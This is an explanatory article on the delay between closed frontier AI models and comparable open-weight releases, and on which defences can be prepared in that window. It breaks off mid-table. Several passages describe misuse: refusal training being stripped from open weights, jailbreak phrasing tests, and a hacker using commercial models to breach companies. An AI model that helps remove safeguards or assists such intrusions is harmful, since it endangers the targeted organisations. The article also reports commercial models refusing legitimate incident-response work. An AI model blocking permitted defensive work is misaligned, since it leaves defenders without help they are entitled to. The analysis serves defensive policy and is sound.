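# Preparing defences before frontier AI capabilities reach open-weight models

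## Closed models, open weights and the delay between them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that build the strongest ones have mostly kept them on their own servers and sold access. Some months later, another developer usually publishes a model of similar ability that anyone can download, and from then on nobody controls who uses it or for what. Some of these models' abilities are useful to criminals, such as finding security flaws in software, imitating voices and forging documents. Researchers and government bodies have therefore proposed that defenders use this delay to prepare. A software maker could fix flaws in its products, a company that sells synthetic DNA could screen its orders, and a bank could stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

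### Weights, and who holds them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer feeds the program huge quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output improves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Training is very expensive, and the resulting file of weights contains nearly everything the model can do. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it again, while everyone else has to go through the owner.

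The developer of a closed model does not release its weights. Users send it text through a chat window or from their own programs and receive text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that turns input into output through a hidden procedure, which may include processing before and after the model, or several models working together. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude models are closed.

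An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Under this definition, the developer must release the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the pieces the model processes), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot (the Kimi models) and Z.ai (the GLM models), publish many of the strongest open-weight models. OpenAI, Google and Amazon have also published some.

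People often call these models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Özcan and colleagues explain that open source traditionally means the code, data and methods are all available, whereas many "open" AI developers withhold their training data or part of their code. Outsiders can't rebuild such a model from scratch, but they can change what it does by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on material they choose. Licences do little to stop them. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

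Open weights also have benefits. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists several. An organisation can run the model privately without sending data to the provider, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it for years, because no provider can alter it or switch it off. Some safety research also needs the weights, including some of AISI's own.

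### Why a capability gets cheaper after it first appears

The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Helen Toner builds on this difference in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Watching the most expensive systems shows how fast AI is advancing, but anyone worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to account for more and more people being able to afford it. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, found an even shorter delay in August 2025. According to *Open-weight models*, a running list of their findings, models that fit on consumer graphics chips match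 frontier performance within a year or less.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0 on the institute's general index of capability, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2, a difference well inside the margin of error. Its training took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly an eleventh as many. Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative, so the ratio could be some way off.

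The cost of reproducing a frontier capability falls for several reasons. Chips improve, and researchers find training methods that use less computation. The first developer has also shown that the capability is achievable, which saves later ones some dead ends. Later developers can also use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many observers credit distillation with much of the recent progress of Chinese companies, and several of those companies deny it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (November 2026). Closed developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic described new defences against it in October 2026, and some developers now obscure their models' intermediate reasoning, which is valuable training material for anyone trying to copy them.

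Running a model can get cheaper too. AISI compared costs on security tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices, and AISI warns that actual computing costs may differ.

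### What a developer can no longer do after release

Every request to a closed model passes through machines that the developer controls, and most of the developer's safeguards depend on this. The developer can monitor traffic for signs of abuse and run classifiers, which are separate programs that check each request or answer and block the dangerous ones. It can also ban accounts, or reserve sensitive functions for people whose identity it has checked. Closed models can still be misused, and Özcan and colleagues report that techniques for getting round safeguards have kept pace with the safeguards on the latest models. But when somebody finds a way round a safeguard, the developer can repair it for every user at once, and as a last resort it can withdraw the model.

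Once the weights are public, the model runs on computers the developer doesn't control. The developer can't see requests or ban accounts, and users can leave out the classifier. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, stays in the weights, but AISI says anyone who has them can often easily reverse it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, tested how well refusal training works in practice in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used publicly known tricks of phrasing. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked for a working attack on a piece of software without stating any malicious intent. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompting, and anyone who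 hosts the model can remove its refusals. Users can also weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which small, apparently harmless fine-tuning had this effect, often without standard tests detecting it.

Publishing a model's weights is permanent. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Sites where developers post models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take a file down, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that is a real obstacle to many casual misusers. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already made, though. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

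### Measuring the lag

The open-weight lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight model. Researchers estimate it indirectly by giving both kinds of model the same tests, finding the earlier closed model whose score the open-weight model matches, and counting the time between the two release dates.

Epoch AI's latest general estimate, from 29 May 2026, is an average of four months. The institute's October 2025 estimate had been three. For each day t from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and computes

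lag(t) = t − s

where s is the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open-weight model. It then averages over all the days. "Not significantly better" is a generous test. Epoch recalculates its index many times on resampled benchmark results, and an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. If Epoch instead required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average would be six months.

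Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter rule. It came out on 20 April 2026 with an index score of 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. By this measure, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and counted the lag in days. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December it still led the open-weight models, but the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by one day each day until somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model, and then it drops. Measured at release, Raschka's other examples range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to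 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

Epoch gives two reasons to think that four months is too short. Leading companies don't always release their best models, so the real frontier may be ahead of the one in the data. Open-weight models also do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. CAISI saw something similar with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, which could not have leaked into the training data.

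The delay also varies by capability. Epoch found open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for cyber capability as of October 2026. By contrast, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind on cyber than overall, matching a closed model from February 2026 on cyber and one from December 2025 overall. A defender who plans around the general average could misjudge the delay for a particular capability by several months in either direction.

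Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the lag could widen to nine months for Chinese models, as the United States tightens access to advanced chips and closed developers make distillation harder. Raschka's measurements a few weeks later don't yet show the forecast widening for the leading Chinese model.

### The defensive window and how it ends

Defenders need to know more than the lag between release dates. The welfare model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes that lag from the time a given actor takes to find a substitute for the model they can't have, and from the attacks or protections that people actually put to use. A well-funded group may find a substitute early, while a less skilled one may need months after downloading a model before it can use it. A defender may have an excellent tool and never install it.

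The defensive window is the period when people know a capability exists but attackers cannot yet freely use it. AISI calls it "preparation time", and Toner calls it the adaptation buffer. It starts when the capability becomes publicly known, which can be well after the developer first has the model. If a company tests a new model in private for two months, those months count towards the lag but give outside defenders no time to prepare.

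The first way exclusivity can end is that somebody publishes an open-weight equivalent. This permanently removes both the exclusivity and the safeguards. It can be gradual, because the strongest open-weight models need powerful hardware (CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud), and an attacker with an ordinary computer has to wait for a smaller model. Toner also raises the possibility that, without any new release, somebody will discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking.

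A rival's public release can close the window sooner. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever recorded in two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to chosen users, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale. In CAISI's tests, which ran both models with their system-level safeguards off, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles against 65.6% for Mythos Preview, but it was well behind at building working exploits (40.7% against 57.2%). The public gets GPT-5.5 with the safeguards on, so its release closes the window only partly. Attackers can buy access, but they still have to get past the filters and avoid a ban.

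Theft or a leak could end the delay without a release date, which makes it the hardest case to plan for. If the stolen copy spreads openly, the effect is the same as an open-weight release. If the thief keeps it private, they have the model without the developer's safeguards, while defenders may still believe they have time. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make securing the weights one of three parts of their plan to keep dangerous models from spreading. Toner criticises their strategy but is open to such measures as part of a broader plan.

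A defender is anyone whose work reduces the harm of misuse. In cybersecurity, defenders are software makers, the volunteers who maintain free software, and the organisations that have to install security fixes. In biology, they are mainly the companies that make DNA to order. Banks that verify customers by voice are also defenders, as are agencies and businesses that check identity documents and faces, and toolmakers, publishers and online platforms that try to detect machine-made text and images. AI developers and government testers such as AISI and CAISI are defenders too, because the others often depend on them to learn that a capability exists.

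## The argument that the delay gives defenders time

Toner, a former OpenAI board member, set out the argument in 2025, when she was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. She accepts the premises of a line of reasoning she often heard from people who work on AI safety, but not its usual conclusion that governments must keep dangerous models from spreading at all. The premises are that AI is getting better at coding and science, and that at some point it could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release an engineered pathogen. Some people will try, and existing protections won't reliably stop them.

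Her reason is that copying a capability gets cheaper over time, which makes a policy with a frontier target very different from one with a fixed-capability target. A frontier target covers the best systems in the world at a given time, which governments can monitor because few organisations can afford to build them. A fixed-capability target covers one particular ability, which more people can afford every year. Misuse calls for fixed-capability targets because terrorists and criminals don't need the best model in the world, only one that is good enough.

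Toner compares this with nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation has worked fairly well because a bomb takes a good deal of highly enriched uranium, which only specialised facilities can produce. If the necessary amount and enrichment kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects controls on AI models to become more invasive and less effective in the same way.

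Many supporters of open models conclude from this that nobody should try to restrict anything. Toner objects that this does nothing about the danger. She proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Much of the preparation has nothing to do with AI. In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Helen Toner*), she gave the example of how good the FBI is at detecting plots before they get very far. She also said that societies have a good record of absorbing technologies that alarmed people at first.

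Her buffer runs from a clear forecast of a capability to the moment when the capability is widely available. Limited restrictions lengthen it by delaying wide availability, and she approves of the current lag between closed models and their open equivalents. The buffer also grows when better forecasting gives earlier warning, and she praises the trials in which companies measure how much their models help people with dangerous biology. A forecast can come before any model has the capability, so her buffer can begin sooner than the defensive window.

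Toner warns that the delay may not be enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic or geopolitical turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single buffer could be too short, or the necessary changes too hard to make. Her argument covers only people misusing AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against a loss of control of systems more capable than humans, a danger humanity has no experience with.

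Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, start from the same fact but see less value in restriction. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they estimate that the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities is a few months at most. If restriction gains no more time than that, they argue, the urgent priority is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They worry that governments trying to maintain the gap would then have to license models, restrict open weights and control research. They accept some delay, though, because testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time.

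A gap of a few months gives a software maker time to fix a flaw, but it's too short for a country to rebuild its water utilities' computer systems. Projects that large have to start before the dangerous model exists, so Toner's early forecasts are more valuable than a slightly later release date.

### Five premises

A defensive window helps only if five conditions hold. These conditions are the test for each documented case, from software flaws and DNA orders to cloned voices and forged documents.

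1. Exclusivity: attackers lack the capability during the window.
2. Warning: defenders learn that the capability exists.
3. Feasibility: a useful defence exists.
4. Timely action: the defence is in use before the window closes.
5. Durability: the defence still works afterwards.

### Exclusivity

Giving attackers and defenders the same tool at the same time may not help defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race over a software flaw as a game played in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find the flaw and build a working attack, while the defender has to find it, write, test and publish a fix, and wait for users to install it. A better AI model speeds up both sides, but the attacker has fewer steps and tends to finish first. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o through three intermediate models to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks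 rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses hardly changed.

The result was different when the defender got the newest model early. With two flaws in play, the developer's best choice was to give defenders Mythos Preview 24 rounds, or about 168 days, before everyone else, and the frequency of attacks fell from 0.34 to 0.27. But the analysis assumes that the attacker stays one generation behind until the developer releases the new model, so no rival, thief or open-weight publisher can end the window early. The 168 days are longer than Epoch AI's four-month average lag, though a little shorter than the six to seven months that Barry estimated for cyber capability. A panel of AI-generated expert personas estimated the success rates from benchmark results, and the researchers treat the length of the window as approximate.

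Experience with fuzzers, programs that test software automatically, is more encouraging about equal access. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and that anyone could download them. Defenders did well with them, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Landolt and colleagues leave out this advantage by giving both sides of their game the same chance of finding a flaw with the same model. The disagreement is therefore about whether defenders' knowledge of their own systems outweighs attackers' shorter route.

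The most direct objection to relying on exclusive access is that the period of exclusivity is already over. Tom Uren's June 2026 security newsletter, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of modest skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Neither was a frontier model any longer, and Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-class model on their desk.

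The case shows that ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model, but it is weaker evidence about the newest abilities, which are the ones a developer would withhold. Uren himself writes that attackers can't yet simply tell an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, and that testers found Kimi K2.5 weaker than closed models from the same period at finding and exploiting flaws. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), using an open-weight model replaces the provider's fees with the costs of computing, engineering, maintenance and checking the results. A developer can therefore keep exclusive access to one capability after losing it for another.

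The argument can also hold against some attackers and fail against others, so anyone making it needs to specify which attackers they mean. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, from opportunists who act only when access is easy. The sophisticated group may be able to steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model. Small defenders often can't do any of these. Under the paper's simplest assumptions, restriction gives the sophisticated group an advantage exactly when it finds substitutes faster than defenders do. Opportunists rarely find substitutes, so restriction holds back nearly all of them.

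Brian Williamson, a consultant, makes the harsher version of this point in an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He thinks restriction will at best delay determined hackers and at worst hinder defenders. His example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI agents carried out during a security test. Hugging Face tried to use commercial frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Williamson writes that this defused the danger.

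*Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes one intrusion, in which the response team had more than 17,000 recorded attacker events to analyse. The commercial models it tried refused requests that contained real attack material, but GLM-5.2 helped the team reconstruct the intrusion and identify the affected credentials. Nobody ran the same analysis on several models for comparison or measured how often such refusals happen. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having one's own vetted model in reserve.

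The incident is good evidence that safeguards can block defenders along with attackers. Giving chosen defenders early access is meant to avoid that, but it disadvantages defenders who are not chosen. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) support managed access in *Beyond Glasswing* but list this as one of its drawbacks, along with the delay to useful products.

### Warning

Defenders have good reason to expect a warning before dangerous capabilities spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how, as computing gets cheaper, more people can afford any given capability, but anyone with a fixed budget can also reach a higher one. The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead, and because some abilities appear only above a certain scale, they are likely to discover the dangerous ones first. These spenders are a few large companies, which are much easier to monitor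 than everyone who might later download a model.

However, a company can fail to notice that its model has a dangerous capability, or notice and not tell anyone. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Toner on The Cognitive Revolution, mentioned the company founded by former OpenAI researcher Ilya Sutskever, which says it will release nothing until it has built superintelligence. If every developer worked like that, defenders might learn of a capability only when an attacker used it.

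Warnings can also be wrong, and a company that announces that its model is too dangerous to release is advertising the model. Ee and Kraprayoon note that restricted access makes it hard for outsiders to check such claims, including the claim that Mythos was a "game-changing" advance. A utility with a small security budget might reasonably wait for proof and lose the time the warning was meant to give it.

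Testing by outside bodies such as AISI and CAISI partly addresses both worries, as long as developers give them access to models before release. A false alarm also does less harm when the precaution is worth taking anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor favour better screening of DNA orders, for instance, because it helps whether or not the person placing the order used AI. An expensive measure that makes sense only if the warning is true needs better evidence than a company's announcement.

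### Feasibility

Most of the defences that AI companies propose fail for open-weight models, because refusal training, classifiers and account bans don't constrain someone who has downloaded the model. On this view, there is no real plan for a dangerous open-weight model, only worldwide surveillance of the people who run such models or the hope that the owners of far stronger closed models will neutralise every threat. Neither would be ready in a few months, and the surveillance would be a disaster for civil liberties.

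This is true of the companies' safeguards, but the delay also gives people time to build defences outside the model, which don't depend on who holds the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, access to specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Defenders can work on each of these barriers. Likewise, once a computer has been updated to fix a software flaw, attackers can't exploit that flaw, however good their model is.

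The reply works only where an attack has some step outside the model that defenders can make harder. Forgery may have very few such steps. A cloned voice can go straight into a phone call, so defenders have to stop trusting voices. Toner also allows that overhauling the security of critical infrastructure might be extremely difficult. Each capability has to be assessed separately, and for some it may be impossible to have a useful defence ready in time.

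### Timely action

Attackers can usually start sooner than defenders. On The Cognitive Revolution, Toner contrasted a disaffected teenager in a basement, who could soon use a newly released model in an attack, with the thousands of organisations that run American infrastructure. Those organisations have very old code and update their office computers and industrial equipment on different schedules. She called it naive to think that all will be well because AI helps defenders more in the long run.

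*Who Does Withholding Delay?* turns this race into a formula. Let T_P be the time at which defenders finish deploying their protection, T_S the time at which a capable attacker finds a substitute, and τ the date of public release. The window works only if T_P comes before both of the others. If defenders finish at a constant average rate μ and attackers succeed at a constant average rate λ, the probability of that is

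P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

with time in years. The paper's illustrative values are μ = 2.5, which means that defenders need about five months on average, and λ = 0.95, which means that attackers need a little over a year. With a four-month window, the formula gives a 50% chance that the protection is in place in time. An endless window would raise this only to 72%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. Keeping the window at four months and making defenders twice as fast would also give 72%. If defenders instead need a year on average, the chance drops to about 25%.

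These rates are unmeasured assumptions, and real organisations don't finish at a constant random rate. Still, the calculation shows why a long window can help little. In the paper's extreme case, attackers find substitutes in three months on average and defenders need two years. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would add almost nothing.

Ee and Kraprayoon illustrate the same point with China's response to Covid-19. Lockdowns kept the virus out for about two years, but China's vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them. When the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed. Ee and Kraprayoon fear a similar outcome in cybersecurity if companies give out early access and do nothing more. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, began with organisations at the leading edge of the software industry, while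 many hospitals, utilities and ports are years behind.

Proponents of this argument want governments to decide which defenders to help first, pay for tools that work in those defenders' systems, and send engineers to install them. Helping a cloud provider or security contractor reaches all its customers at once, while helping a water company protects an essential service. Some of this work has started. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospital systems. Proponents think markets are unlikely to provide this help alone, because small and varied customers with little money don't attract many vendors.

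The harder problem is whether governments can do this in a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the American federal government currently can, since resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. Restricting a handful of AI companies takes only an executive decision, which helps explain its appeal even if it achieves less. Government isn't the only bottleneck. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, software security is now limited by the work of confirming reported flaws, the capacity of the people who maintain the code, and the ability to absorb fixes.

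### Durability

Some defences work only while the defender has the better model. Landolt and colleagues' game shows why these are fragile. The benefit came from the gap between the two sides, and raising both to the same higher level brought almost none. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares this to the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones helped Ukraine defend itself against a larger and better-equipped opponent, but the early advantage wore off once both sides had them.

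A common reply is that defenders can always use the newest model against attackers who have last year's. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, such as when a GPT-6-level system defends against GPT-5-level hacking. She counts it as one part of preparation and doesn't rely on it. This approach requires defenders to keep replacing their tools, and organisations that were slow to install the first defence will probably be slow to install the second.

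Defences that remove a weakness last longer. If a bank stops accepting voices as proof of identity, better voice cloning won't help criminals pass its identity checks. Toner discussed software that developers have mathematically proved correct, which AI may make much cheaper to write. She thinks the world faces a dangerous transition, after which defenders could be better off than before. The history of fuzzers supports her, because they became standard defensive tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders also had years to recover then, whereas now they may face a stronger model every few months.

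### Would defenders have acted anyway?

Suppose a bank stops using voice recognition eight months after a developer shows that its model can clone voices, and two months before an open-weight model can do the same. All five premises of the argument hold, but the delay may still have made no difference, because the bank might already have scheduled the change after some ordinary frauds. Showing that the delay helped would require knowing what the bank would have done if everyone had had the capability from the first day, which nobody can observe.

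The attackers' side has the same problem. If no wave of attacks follows an open-weight release, the defence may have worked, or criminals may have had easier ways to make money or not yet learned to use the new model. Even a wave of attacks wouldn't prove the window was useless, since the attacks might have been worse without the preparation.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls for developers to record which defenders got access, how long each took to put a protection into use, how often providers refused legitimate defensive work, and when substitutes became available. Without such records, the paper argues, nobody can tell a real head start from "privileged access that never became protection". These records are still scarce. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes AI-assisted discoveries of software flaws to defenders. It reported that the clearinghouse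 had begun to receive and rank these discoveries, but gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

In the meantime, the best evidence is indirect. The case that a window helped is stronger if defenders changed course soon after the warning and similar organisations without warning or early access did not. It is stronger still if the defence needed the new capability, as when a model finds flaws that earlier tools had missed for years. It is weak if the defenders were carrying out a plan that predated the model.

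## Which defences can be prepared in advance

Defenders can intervene at several points between a model's release and the damage somebody does with it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five stages: somebody develops a capability, more people gain access to it (diffusion), somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, that use causes an initial harm if it succeeds, and the initial harm has a wider impact. Refusal training, account bans and withheld weights all act on the first two stages, and the paper calls them capability-modifying interventions. Adaptation means adjusting the rest of society to reduce the damage, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. Climate policy has the same split between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

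Bernardi and colleagues divide protective measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. Their running example is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to reach confidential files. As avoidance, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, so that the attack is harder to attempt. The threat of punishment also counts as avoidance. As defence, the company can train staff to spot such emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, which lowers the chance that the attack works. This use of "defence" is narrower than the ordinary one, which covers all three kinds of measure. As a remedy, the company can keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief gains less from what he takes.

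Bernardi and colleagues also define resilience as a society's capacity to repeatedly identify and assess risks and possible responses, carry out the best responses and measure whether they work. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also use the word for withstanding harm. A hospital with backup generators is resilient in that sense, while a health service is resilient in Bernardi and colleagues' sense if it notices a new kind of attack, orders the generators and checks that they start. A short defensive window strains this ability to respond more than the ability to withstand harm. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm.

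The chain shows where a measure acts but not how long it takes to prepare. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides part of the missing information. It examines when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders, and much of its answer depends on whether an effective solution exists and how hard it is to spread. Digital systems are usually the easiest to fix on a large scale, while physical equipment and social habits are much harder to change. Knowing what defenders need before they can begin also helps in judging what they can prepare within a few months.

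### When a warning is enough

Some defences can be prepared knowing only that a new model is coming. One is to restrict the use of login codes sent by text message. A caller who sounds like a bank employee can talk a customer into reading the code aloud, and AI makes such calls cheaper. In July 2025, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) revised the login guidance of NIST, the American standards agency. According to *NIST SP 800-63B Rev 4*, a blog post by TypingDNA, which sells an alternative, the new edition classes codes sent over the phone network as "restricted", meaning that organisations must meet extra conditions to use them.

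The bank or employer that runs the login has to make the change, and it can do so without seeing the new model. It also can't count on the guidance being updated in time. The previous edition dated from March 2020, and the next came more than five years later.

Stockpiling protective equipment against an outbreak is similar. Toner includes it in a list she describes as a sketch by a non-expert. Health ministries can buy masks before anyone knows which pathogen they will face, and attackers gain nothing useful by learning that a country has stockpiled masks or that a bank has stopped texting security codes.

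Since these measures don't depend on the model, there is little reason to wait for a window to open before preparing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that policymakers who act too early risk ineffective or even harmful interventions. That warning applies more to a law written around one model's supposed abilities than to masks, which are worth having anyway.

### Work that has to wait for the model

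A software maker can't search its own code with a new model until the AI developer grants access, and any delay uses up part of the period before open-weight models have the same capability. The software maker also has to free up engineers to deal with what the search finds.

Some of the groundwork can be done in advance. DARPA, the American military research agency, and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, began investing in tougher infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws had spread. Toner wants defensive products designed to benefit as models improve, so that defenders don't have to start again with each release.

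However, early access doesn't remove the shortage of people to confirm and fix flaws. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* observes that generating candidate attacks often takes fewer resources than validating every patch.

Fixes can also help attackers. The code for Google's Chrome browser is public, and a fix appears there before it reaches users, so anyone who reads it in the meantime can learn what was wrong. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) calls this interval the "N-day" patch gap and explains how Google is trying to shorten it. In September 2026 Chrome moved from a new release every four weeks to one every two, partly because automated AI tools and reports from outsiders were producing more patches. Google had already introduced weekly security updates in 2023, according to *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (2026). A software maker that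 publishes hundreds of fixes found with a new model also gives attackers hundreds of hints, so the value of finding those flaws depends on how quickly the fixes are installed.

### Detectors and their supply of samples

A detector is a program that learns from examples to recognise machine-made material. An AI developer can supply the examples, and a platform or publisher has to run the detector. In 2019 a University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to learn how to detect it. Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the team kept only the Grover articles that had got past the detector, it was worse at spotting the remaining articles unless the team trained it on many of them, "like a vaccine".

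An attacker with a copy of the detector can do the same filtering, which is one reason Shevlane and Dafoe give for not making detectors freely available. But keeping a detector private leaves out the small publishers and schools that can't build their own.

Samples collected during a defensive window come from the closed model, but the attacker will later use an open-weight one, perhaps fine-tuned, whose output may look different. The window gives defenders time to build a first version of a defence, and somebody then has to keep funding new versions. *Small models, big threats* (2026) notes that spam and spam filters have evolved together for decades and people still use email, so this needn't be hopeless.

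Even a detector that works may be impractical to deploy. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that catching them might have required monitoring calls, paying for a great deal of computing and accepting false alarms about ordinary conversations.

### Replacing what people already own

In February 2026 CISA, the American cyber defence agency, told federal civilian agencies to remove edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, that their manufacturers no longer support. These devices sit at the boundary of a network and are often reachable from the internet. They get no patches for new flaws, so an attacker who finds a flaw can keep using it. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies have three months to list the devices they have and between 12 and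 18 months to remove them.

Making the list alone would take three months of a four-month window, and that timetable applies only to organisations that must follow the directive. CISA can only urge others, in a fact sheet, to review it, so they have to decide for themselves whether to act, and the owners have to find the money.

Replacement can be slow when nobody is in charge of it, as with locks. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. Shevlane and Dafoe quote his view that there was no simple, completely effective answer short of giving up master keys. Owners around the world would have had to change the locks by hand. Governments have a similar problem with paper identity documents, because documents with the old design stay valid until they expire, even after a better one is introduced.

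Projects like these take longer than the lag between any one frontier model and its open-weight equivalents. Özcan and colleagues point to the current stage of open-weight AI as a longer window, in which threats are still comparatively limited and societies can prepare deliberately.

### Four months for a browser and for a factory

Before a frontier capability reaches open-weight models, defenders have to learn what the frontier model can do, build a defence and install it. Installation is fast for a browser that updates itself, but much slower for operational technology, the computers that run pumps, turbines and production lines.

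NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives several reasons why these systems are slow to patch. The vendor and the user both have to test each update thoroughly, and the owner must plan any outage days or weeks ahead. Many systems run old operating systems that their vendors no longer patch, and components often last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five in an office. Dean Parsons, writing for the security training organisation SANS, says that mature operators apply updates during planned engineering maintenance. *OT Patch Management*, a guide from the industrial security vendor Verve Industrial, repeats a commenter's remark that this often happens only once a year. The remark is anecdotal, but a yearly patch cycle is a useful test case.

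Suppose the window lasts 17 weeks, or about four months, and that learning and building take equally long in both cases. The week counts in the table are illustrative assumptions.

| Stage | Self-updating browser | Equipment patched once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning: hear of the capability, get access, try it out | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
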